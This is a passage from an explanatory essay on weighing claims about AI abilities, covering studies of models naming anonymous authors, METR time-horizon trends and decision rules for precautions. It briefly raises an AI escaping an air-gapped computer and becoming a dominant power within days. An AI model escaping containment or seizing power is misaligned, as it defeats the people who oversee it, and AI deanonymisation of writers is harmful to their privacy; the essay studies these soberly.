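| Compare within groups | Use only counties with similar rock and climate | The task becomes harder, so some drop is normal |
| Run an absurd target | Train the same kind of model to predict whether the photographer's surname has an even number of letters | A failure doesn't rule out other shortcuts |
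| Try a very simple model | Use only the average colour of each picture | Colour may be a real clue, as with Devon's red soil |

The first step should be to check that all photos of the same field are on the same side of the split between training and test data. The simple model and the one without pictures should come next, because they take only minutes to run. If the camera type, date and file size alone give 58%, the soil adds almost nothing and there is little reason to send anyone around England.

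*RoentMod*, a March 2026 paper on chest X-rays, edits one feature of an image and leaves the rest alone, which is a more precise version of degrading the input. With the soil photos, someone could change the colour of the ground but keep the camera's noise and the shadows. If the model's answer then changes from Devon to Kent, the model is using the colour.

People who suspect a shortcut should also say which one. "It must be cheating" could explain any success, so no test can count against it. A critic who thinks the model recognises the photographers can predict that it will fail on photos by someone new. If the model still gets 60% right, that critic should consider the soil claim more likely.

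## Finding out for whom and how often it works

A result can pass every check for shortcuts and leaked answers and still hold for only a few people. Someone who hears that AI can name the author of an anonymous text will want to know whose texts it can identify, how often it succeeds, and how many people it names by mistake. In 2026, the evidence on this claim grew from one journalist's experiment in April to a test on about 15,000 private peer reviews in November.

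### Piper's 125 words

The passage that Claude Opus 4.7 attributed to Kelsey Piper came from a draft about the television series *Servant of the People*. Given the same text, ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Piper writes in The Argument that she used Claude in incognito mode with memory off. In case Claude could still identify her through her account, a friend repeated the test on his own computer, and she ran it again through the API, the connection programmers use. Claude gave the same answer both times.

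A political column limits the likely authors, so Piper also tried other kinds of writing. Claude identified her as the author from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The essay describes her as a competitive debater, and she admits this might have helped.

She also looked for failures, which makes her account much more useful than a screenshot. Claude couldn't name friends of hers who publish little under their own names. When she gave it a close friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members of the group, including Piper.

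One reader suggested that Claude might name Piper because its training data shows her asking models to guess authors, which would make her name a good guess whenever anyone ran this test. Another reader tried her passage and got Alexander and Yglesias, then realised that Claude was mostly naming writers from a list in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Saved preferences can therefore distort this test, but here they had made Claude less likely to name Piper.

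Claude doesn't just name Piper whenever someone plays the game, because it named the journalist Megan McArdle when she played. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter pieces of her unpublished writing to see how little it needed to name her. It needed 1,441 words of a romance novel, 1,132 words of science fiction and 124 words from the best passage of a eulogy for her mother.

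### Famous writers and their neighbours

Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that Claude recognises the style of a circle of writers and then names its most famous member. Mills argues this in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*. Mills has written publicly for over ten years, but Claude couldn't identify Mills even from a published post that accidentally included the blog's title.

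Piper's own drafts can't be used to tell this explanation from real recognition, because both predict the answer "Kelsey Piper" (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Texts by other people in her circle are more informative, and her friend's messages, which Claude attributed to Piper, give Mills some support. Similarly, a Finnish blogger from the same online community found that Claude could recognise his unpublished fiction, but another Finn there said that Claude kept mistaking his own writing for the blogger's.

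The best early counterexample came from Stevens, a much less famous writer. In *Claude knows who you are*, he describes giving Opus 4.7 two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly mentioned online. Claude reliably named him, although it said it didn't know who he was. He told Claude in his request that it had recognised him in earlier tests, but Claude couldn't name him from the request alone.

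He estimated that the test worked at least 90% of the time on the first day and about 15% of the time on the next. Some people who tried his text got his name, while others got the names of better-known bloggers. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse. It often refused to guess, and when it did guess, it never named him. Other writers noticed the same decline, though Opus 4.8 still identified one of them from 500 words of an unpublished post.

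These tests can't show whether Opus 4.8 had lost the ability or had learned not to use it. Refusals can depend heavily on how people access a model. Desai and colleagues found that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when used through Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when used through the API.

Anecdotes also can't show how often the ability works. Enthusiasts call it "truesight", and the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a list of links on gwern.net, includes several posts from 2026 by or about people Claude had recognised. As with the photo screenshots, people mostly share the successes. One sceptical reader imagined that 1,000 people try the test each week and only the ten who succeed write about it.

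### Matching accounts to people

Measuring a success rate requires choosing the cases in advance and counting all of them. Lermen and colleagues had done this in February 2026 for a related task, identifying people from what they reveal in their posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to work out who each person was.

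The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its recall was 67% and its precision 90%.

These users were probably easier to identify than most. People who link a forum account to their real name have little reason to hide their employer, city or career in their posts, and the researchers left those details in. Someone with a secret account may be more careful. The researchers expect the system to identify fewer people in real use, but they see no reason for it to make more wrong guesses, since it can decline to answer when the clues are weak. That is plausible, though it depends on the system detecting when they are weak.

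A smaller test was more realistic. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged that it got nine right and two wrong, though they couldn't fully verify the matches. Those nine were 27% of the scientists it tried to identify and 7% of all 125.

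In another test, they split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into posts from the main film forum and posts from smaller film forums. A system then tried to match each user's two sets of posts, using only the films they had discussed and their opinions of them. At 90% precision, it matched 8.5% of users. The figure was 3.1% for users with only one film in common between the two sets and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

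In this paper, AI identified 67%, 27% or 3% of people, depending on the test, so a headline could truthfully use any of those figures. For someone worried about their own account, the most relevant figure comes from the test whose subjects revealed about as much as they have.

The researchers say that their system relies on the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, so the paper gives little support to the idea that AI picks up clues no human could. They say the main change is the cost. Running the agent cost between one and four dollars per person and took minutes, while they estimate that an investigator might need hours. At that price, someone could search for thousands of people who would never have been worth an investigator's time.

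### Fifteen thousand peer reviews

Desai's team ran a test closer to Piper's experiment, using 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One team member had helped run the conference, and he did this part alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Each model received the text of a single review, with no web search, no list of candidates and no other samples of anyone's writing.

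| Model | Reviewers named correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

This result answers most of the doubts about the anecdotes. Every review counted, so nobody could report only the successes. The reviewers weren't asking Claude to guess who they were, and no account settings could reveal thousands of different names. The worry about accounts was reasonable, because in an early trial the team saw Anthropic's programming tool quote the account holder's email address when naming the author of a text. Mills's explanation can't explain much of the score either. The reviewers averaged fewer than five reviews each, so a model that always named a few prominent people in the field would rarely have been right.

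The models may have relied on more than prose style, because a review also reveals what the reviewer knows and cares about, and sometimes which papers they want cited. In a separate set of 1,559 published reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others.

The researchers also tested how well Opus 5.5 could identify authors from its knowledge of a field. They took 34 new papers on language technology and asked it to name two people who worked on each problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords, and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. When it read the whole paper and had to name an author, it was right 76% of the time. Knowing who works on what therefore explains much of the success with papers, and probably some of the success with reviews. This matters little to a reviewer who wants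 to stay anonymous, but it weakens the claim that AI can identify anyone by their writing style.

Machine-learning researchers are also unusually easy to identify, because they publish a lot of text that models learn from. Given Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right username 31% of the time, and its success rate varied greatly with how much the person had posted.

| Texts | Share that Fable 5.2 named correctly |
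|---|---|
| Comments by users with no other posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Comments by users with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Comments by users with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a book-review site | 4% |
| Stories by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

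The 69% figure in the paper's summary therefore describes only very active users. Accuracy also varied greatly with the subject of the forum. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on forums that help with coding.

At the other extreme, Opus 5.5 was tested on 91 stories by writers unknown to it and identified none of the writers. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something happens zero times in *n* tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 3.3%. Opus 5.5 was therefore quite unlikely to identify an unknown writer, though the result doesn't prove that it never could.

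Fable 5.2 also did better with longer stories. It identified who wrote 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, and famous authors may have written more of the long ones, but the difference fits McArdle's experience with her novels.

The task is easier when there are fewer possible answers, as we would expect from counting bits. When Fable 5.2 received the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. In Lermen's test with LinkedIn, the matching system found 68% of true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision.

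### Familiarity and confidence

Outsiders can't inspect what the leading models trained on, so Desai's team gave the models only a person's name or username and asked how familiar they were with that person, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

The answers predicted success well. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the conference reviews by people it had rated 3 and none of those by people it had rated 0. For Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a simple count of each user's posts.

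Stevens seems to be an exception, since Claude named him while saying it didn't know him. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also named the writer for between 1% and 4% of texts by people they rated 0. Someone a model names this way is also much more likely to write about it than someone it doesn't.

The amount of reasoning a model does can change whom it recognises. With little reasoning, Fable 5.2 identified 8% of comments from accounts it knew slightly, and at the maximum setting it identified 38%. For accounts it knew very well, the setting made almost no difference. A quick test with little reasoning may therefore falsely reassure people the model knows only slightly.

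The models also stated how confident they were in each name. On texts published online, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%, which it did for a quarter of its answers. For every 100 texts, someone who kept only those confident answers would have 25 names, about 22 of them right. The other 75 answers would include about five correct names.

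The system is therefore more useful than an overall accuracy of 27% makes it sound, because its stated confidence is often a good guide to which answers to trust. This doesn't hold for every model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the least accurate of the five but had the highest average confidence. A model's stated confidence is worth using only after someone has compared it with that model's results.

Desai's team also measured progress across 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text and which of them came up with its ideas. In 2024, GPT-4o got both answers right 27% of the time, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.2 reached 59% in 2025, and the best models now reach 91%. These figures don't measure progress in naming people, for which the main comparison covers only five models. The clearest sign of progress there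 is that Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of Reddit comments, while Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, identified 17%.

### Searching for a rare author

Precision falls when the target is rare, as it did for the AI-text detector, and one person's posts can be far rarer than AI-written texts. Suppose a company wants to search a million anonymous posts for the 100 that one former employee wrote. Its system has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of other people's posts.

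- It finds 90 of the employee's 100 posts.
- It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 posts, which is 9,999.
- Of the 10,089 flagged posts, only 90 are the employee's, so the precision is 0.9%.

In a test with 100 posts by the employee and 100 by other people, the same system would have a precision of 99%.

A flag raises the chance that a post is the employee's from one in 10,000 to about one in 112, so an investigator with other evidence could use the flags to decide where to look first. But a manager who treated each flag as proof would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

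The false-positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000 for half the flags to be right, and one in 100,000 for 90% to be right. By the rule of thumb above, demonstrating the lower rate takes about 300,000 posts by other people without a single false flag, and few studies are that large.

A false-positive rate also depends on whom the system is looking for. A model that has to name one author out of everyone alive will almost never name an obscure person by mistake, but it is more likely to wrongly name a famous one. If Claude tends to answer "Kelsey Piper" for people who write like her, a search for Piper's anonymous posts could wrongly flag posts by many of her friends.

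### When there may be no match

Most of Lermen and colleagues' tests guaranteed that each person they searched for was somewhere among the candidates. In real searches, the person may have no second account at all, and then every name the system gives is wrong. The researchers therefore worked out how precision depends on the share of searches that have a match, which they call π:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

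*T* is the share of existing matches that the system finds. *W* is how often it picks the wrong candidate when a match exists, and *F* is how often it picks anyone when there is no match. The table uses invented values of 50% for *T*, 5% for *W* and 2% for *F*.

| Searches that have a match | Precision |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| One in 2 | 88% |
| One in 10 | 68% |
| One in 100 | 20% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.2% |

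A study that includes only people with a match measures *T* and *W*, but it can't reveal *F*, which dominates the lower rows.

To measure *F*, the researchers ran their system on 5,000 Reddit users who had a match and 5,000 who didn't. With a stricter threshold, the system names someone only when it is very confident, which lowers *F* but means the system finds fewer matches. The researchers calculated that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

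That figure is much less certain than it looks. With so few matches, the formula gives 90% precision only if *F* is at most about one in a million. A single mistake among the 5,000 users without a match would put *F* at one in 5,000, about 200 times too high, so the estimate must come from a threshold at which the system made none. But zero mistakes in 5,000 searches is compatible with a true rate of about three in 5,000, which would make the precision around 1.5%.

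The system may be as precise as the researchers calculated, but they would need a far larger test to show it. They also conjecture, more broadly, that such systems can find the few identifiable people even when matches are very rare. The evidence is much better when matches are fairly common, because a rate of three in 5,000 would then do little harm.

### Best case and consistency

A success rate can also hide how much a system's answers vary between attempts. Desai's team ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments. It named the right user at least once for 37% of the comments and all five times for 25%. On any single run, it was right about 31% of the time. Someone who plans to act on the system's answers should care more about the 25% figure than the 37% that a seller might quote.

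Repeating the question can help catch mistakes, because Fable 5.2's wrong answers tended to change between runs. It gave the same name in all five runs for 32.6% of comments and the right name in all five for 25%, so a name that came up every time was correct about 77% of the time.

Repetition doesn't always work this well. The results Kelly and colleagues got with simple questions show why. The best models scored about 97% on one try but 86% for consistency. The table gives the results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model they tested.

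| GPT-6.2 Astra's task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Answer a question correctly on one try | 97.8% |
| Answer the same question correctly four times in a row | 97.5% |
| Answer four related questions correctly four times each | 92.4% |

If the model's errors had been random, it would have answered the same question correctly four times in a row only 91.5% of the time. Instead, nearly all its wrong answers came from questions it got wrong every time. Repeating a question would therefore rarely have exposed a mistake, but asking a slightly different one often would have. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a group of four similar questions, they were usually all on one question.

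Varying the input is a better check for this kind of error than repeating the same input. Someone testing whether a model can recognise a writer should try several passages, and someone testing photos of soil should photograph the same field from several places.

The researchers didn't test people for the same consistency, so a rate of 86% on easy questions isn't necessarily worse than human. People were right 90.8% of the time on a single try. If their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since people's errors also cluster.

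Most of the models' errors came from misreading pictures, so they matter especially for claims that AI can sense things people can't. The two largest causes of wrong answers were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). People were most accurate on picture questions and less accurate on arithmetic and logic, while the models were best at mathematics and worst on pictures.

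More reasoning didn't fix this. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of groups in which it got everything right rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical questions, but only from 67% to 70% for pictures. This suggests that the model often failed to take in the relevant detail in a picture, so it had no correct information to reason from.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong and used mostly AI-generated pictures, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary photos. But they are still a good reason not to treat "superhuman vision" as a single ability. A model may recognise a beach that almost nobody could name and still miscount the kites above it, so how well it locates photos is weak evidence of how well it counts objects, and vice versa.

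Consistency also matters more when users can't check the answer by looking. Anyone can recount the kites, but most users can't tell whether a model is right that some soil comes from Devon or that a retina belongs to a man. Those users have to rely on how often the model was right in earlier cases with known answers, and on how closely those cases resemble the new one.

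## Judging what later systems could do

Nobody can yet test the AI systems of 2028 the way Desai and colleagues could test Claude Fable 5.2 on thousands of peer reviews, so claims about those systems have to rest on arguments and trends. People easily infer too much from both.

### The chimp and the helicopter

One argument is that we can't judge such claims at all, because we can't foresee what a far superior mind would do. *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* illustrates this with a chimp that climbs a tree and feels safe from humans, but could never have predicted ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence might have methods no person could think of, and people who call a feat impossible might not be smart enough to see how to do it.

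Scott Alexander also gives a reply in that essay. Humans can't build starships, but we can tell stories about them, so a starship built by a smarter mind wouldn't baffle us the way a helicopter baffles a chimp. On this view, the step from chimps to humans may have been a one-time gain, and any remaining advances would be things we can already imagine, some of which will get built.

The reply works better for feats than for methods. Someone in 1800 could imagine a weapon that destroys a city, but not nuclear fission. To ask whether an AI system could do a stated task, we only need to imagine the task. But a security team that wants to keep an AI system inside a computer with no network connection has to think of the ways out, which puts the team in much the same position as the chimp.

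A different weakness of the chimp argument is that it supports every feat equally. A chimp that thought "humans may have ways I can't imagine" would have been right to feel unsafe in its tree. But the same reasoning would have led it to expect humans to walk through solid rock. Anyone can make the argument whether or not a feat is possible, so its likelihood ratio for any particular feat is close to 1.

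The analogy of the chimp and the helicopter is still a good reason to leave room for unknown methods. Even if every known way to do a task fails, the probability of success isn't zero, because the list of known ways may be incomplete. But the analogy can't overturn a proved limit such as the data processing inequality, because the helicopter broke no law of physics and the chimp felt safe only because it had never seen anything like one.

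Alexander writes that watching o3 locate photos was the first time he felt like the chimp looking at the helicopter. He became a little calmer when o3 seemed to rely on clues a person can understand, such as plants, rock types and the colour of the sky. A model's account of the clues it used is weak evidence, but o3's failures also suggest that it relied on clues like these. It did badly on a dorm room and a patch of lawn, which give a person few clues too.

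He wasn't sure whether to trust this calm, since anything might look like "simple pattern-matching" once it has happened. One safeguard is to write down before a test which result would be baffling. For instance, if o3 had named the right street from the close-up of the lawn, the helicopter comparison would have been much more convincing.

### What holds an ability back

It is more useful to ask what stops today's systems from doing the task, because better models remove some obstacles and not others.

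| Obstacle | Example | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Judging people's personalities from their Facebook likes | Yes. Software already did this slightly better than people's friends by 2015 |
| Data | Choosing between Newton and Einstein from three frames of a falling apple | No, though it might know what other data to ask for |
| Noise | Predicting where a pinball will be after 30 bounces | No, though it might find a way to steer the ball |
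| Time for experiments | Showing that a drug taken at 60 helps people live to 90 | Partly. It might choose a better drug, but the trial would still take 30 years |
| An unproved assumption | Solving 3-SAT faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allowed | Sometimes. AI refuted this assumption, but it could have turned out to be true |

Many claims face more than one obstacle, so a better model helps only until it reaches the next one. For example, an early model may lack the skill to name English counties from photos of soil, and a later one may have the skill but still lack the data.

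Researchers can sometimes shorten a long experiment. If a blood test one year into a trial of a drug meant to extend life reliably predicted who would live to 90, the trial could be much shorter. But researchers would first have to show that the test works, which could take decades unless old blood samples and records already provide the evidence.

When everyone fails at a task, it can also be hard to tell whether noise makes the task impossible for any mind or whether nobody has been good enough yet.

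### How far AI could out-predict people

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on human expertise to assess how far AI could surpass human experts. He was responding to critics such as the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty builds up so quickly in forecasts that more computing power soon stops helping, and that this limits how intelligent anything can be.

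Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. His best evidence comes from a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The contest used the Brier score, on which a perfect forecaster gets 0 and guessing gets 0.5. After a year, the superforecasters scored 0.25, which is the score for always giving the right answer a probability of 65%. The other participants scored 0.37, which corresponds to 57%. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81%.

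The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters were about events 100 days away. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they beat professional analysts who could read classified reports. A lack of skill must therefore have limited the other forecasters' accuracy.

Sotala thinks AI could go further because people can keep track of so little at once. Their mental simulations typically include about three causes and six steps. One professor used three factors to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He did fairly well, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, apparently because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. A computer model could include that factor and thousands of others, and correct each one as results came in.

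Considering more factors doesn't always improve a prediction, though. Very few factors determine a pinball's path, and all of them are known, but the path is still unpredictable after a dozen bounces. The superforecasters' lead shows that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit of what can be predicted, but not where that limit is.

Learning to predict also requires feedback. Sotala cites a list of experts in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts and parole officers perform badly. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never find out. AI systems have the same problem with questions whose answers arrive slowly or not at all.

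The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range forecasts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who study judgment, concluded that the task is impossible. They argue that no one could have foreseen the twentieth century, because it would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. That is a strong argument against detailed forecasts a century ahead, but a weaker one against forecasts a few years ahead. The fact that experts and newspaper readers failed equally doesn't show that a better forecaster would fail too. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory.

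Sotala concluded that AI might master subjects that are currently too hard for humans. This has held up well so far, since AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He also concluded that an AI system might become a dominant power within days or weeks, but the support for this is much weaker. He found no proof that it must take longer, yet the lack of a known minimum time isn't a reason to expect it to happen quickly.

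### Extending METR's trend

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

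At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, a tenfold increase. If the trend continues, models will reach a horizon of about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

That forecast assumes, first, that the pace holds. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that rate 27 hours would grow to only about 90. If the doubling time halved instead, the result would be about 2,700 hours. The past data fit steady exponential growth well, but the method doesn't require that growth to continue.

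Progress might speed up because AI now does much of the work of improving AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR attributes most of the speed-up to research done by AI. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The 3.6-month figure may already include some of this speed-up, so adding all of it on top could count part of it twice.

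A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this worry, since the extra research effort did produce results. But he thinks the shortage could still become a problem later.

The forecast also assumes that the starting figure is right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of up to that size would put the forecast anywhere from about 120 to 620 hours. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by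 about 30%, though it couldn't rule out 60% or no change.

The least certain assumption may be that 270-hour tasks are harder than 27-hour tasks in the same way that 27-hour tasks are harder than shorter ones. METR's standard method estimates a model's chance *p* of completing a task that takes a person time *t* from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *α* depends on the model and *β* is a positive number. Each doubling of the task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. It was roughly true overall, but tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold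 increases.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why much longer tasks should follow the old pattern. Checking whether they do would also be expensive, because METR has typically had about four people attempt each task, and at that rate a single 270-hour task would take over 1,000 hours of skilled work. Even among the 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 took people eight hours or longer.

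### What the time horizon covers

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI usually finishes tasks several times faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

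Most of the tasks in METR's older set are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. METR compares the models with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers, because an experienced employee would often be faster. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

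The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems.

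In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that everyday work is much harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. He extended the trend in the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time and got 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from inside Google (about nine minutes).

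When Naam compared the same models, the gaps were smaller, at 33 and 41 times. Even those may be too large. His 26.7 hours almost matches METR's November figure for tasks that models complete only half the time, and tasks they complete 80% of the time should be shorter. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil as written. Still, these problems would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap, so it would be unwise to read "270 hours" as "seven weeks of an employee's job".

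The trend is an even weaker guide to tasks limited by their data. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and skilled people have completed most of them, so nearly all the information a model needs is available. In the soil claim, the photo may not contain enough information to identify the county. If it supplied only 1.5 of the 5.6 bits needed, even to someone who knew everything about English soil, the error rate would be at least 55%, by Fano's inequality. Raising a model's time horizon from 27 hours to 270 would still not let it name the right county half the time.

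A single ability can also get worse while the average improves, as when newer OpenAI models were less accurate than o3 at identifying where photos were taken. If a new model gains five points on each of nine tests and loses 20 on the tenth, its average rises by 2.5 points. Someone who needs the ability measured by the tenth test should check the trend in that ability, or test the new model before switching to it.

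### Expecting to be convinced

People who doubt a claim about AI sometimes say that a good demonstration would convince them, and that the next model will probably provide one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has explained what is wrong with this reasoning when it is applied to the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, and the same arithmetic applies to claims about capabilities.

Suppose someone gives the soil claim a probability of 19%. They are 70% sure that next year's model will impress them enough to raise it to 60%, and otherwise they will lower it to 5%. Their probability today should be the average of where they expect to end up:

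0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%

So 19% is too low, given what they expect to see. If they keep it, the chance that the next model convinces them can be only about 25%.

Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because a distant possibility doesn't feel real until they see it up close. He found that he had made it himself in a report on AI risk, where he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these estimates implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems were built, and he realised he would be far more worried than that if he were facing them.

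There is also a limit on how often anyone should expect a large change of mind. If your probability for a claim is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will later be *x* times as high, then *p* must be at least *q* × *x* × *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who gives a claim 1% should therefore think it at most 10% likely that they will ever give it 10%. Likewise, an enthusiast who is 99.99% sure that an ability is coming should be at least 99% sure that they will never drop to 99%.

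One objection is that evidence can also come out the other way. Carlsmith agrees, and adds that it can be fine to know which direction your confidence will probably move. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one percentage point, and the small chance that your confidence will fall to zero balances that gain.

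A less extreme case, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, involves a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign only if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. That is no reason to raise it now, because there is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero.

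A doubter who expects the next model to make them slightly more convinced may be consistent, provided that a disappointing model would make them noticeably less convinced. Someone who would treat a success as proof but ignore a failure is inconsistent.

It also matters whether the future change of mind would be justified. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a fear of flying, who know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because they learn nothing new about the aircraft by boarding it. Similarly, if you expect to be impressed by a launch video that the company would release whether or not the model could read soil, you should plan to discount the video.

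A forecast can look wrong for a while and still turn out to be close. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she now thought her prediction was much too low. But the margin of error on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR's figure on a new and harder set of tasks was 27 hours, fairly close to her original prediction.

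## Acting while the claim is unsettled

Someone can think a claim is probably false and still be right to take precautions in case it's true, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. High stakes lower the probability at which a precaution is worth taking, but they don't make the claim more likely to be true.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and completely prevents a loss *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Someone who does nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while someone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. The precaution therefore pays if

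*p* > *C* / *L*

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 50, the threshold for acting is 1/50, or 2%. The same rule applies to weather forecasts. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. When the probability is just over 10%, about nine in ten precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, but taking them still costs less on average than going without.

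Suppose someone in May 2026 wants to post a frank anonymous review of a former employer, and has also written a lot online under their own name. By then Kelsey Piper had reported that Claude recognised her writing, but Desai and colleagues' large tests wouldn't appear until November. Rewriting the review in a different style would take an hour, and the reviewer thinks losing the employer's reference would be as bad as losing 50 hours.

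The writer loses the reference only if a model can name them while the review is online and the employer thinks to ask it. If the writer puts the chances of these at 30% and 20%, the risk is 6%, well above the threshold. Rewriting would be worthwhile even if the first chance were only 11%. The writer only has to judge whether the ability is at least that likely, not whether Piper's experiment was a fluke, which was hard to judge in May.

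Rewriting might not work against the model, so the table assumes a 50% chance that it does. The table also assumes that staying silent would be as bad for the writer as losing five hours, because the writer wants to warn other people about the employer.

| Choice | Cost of the precaution | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
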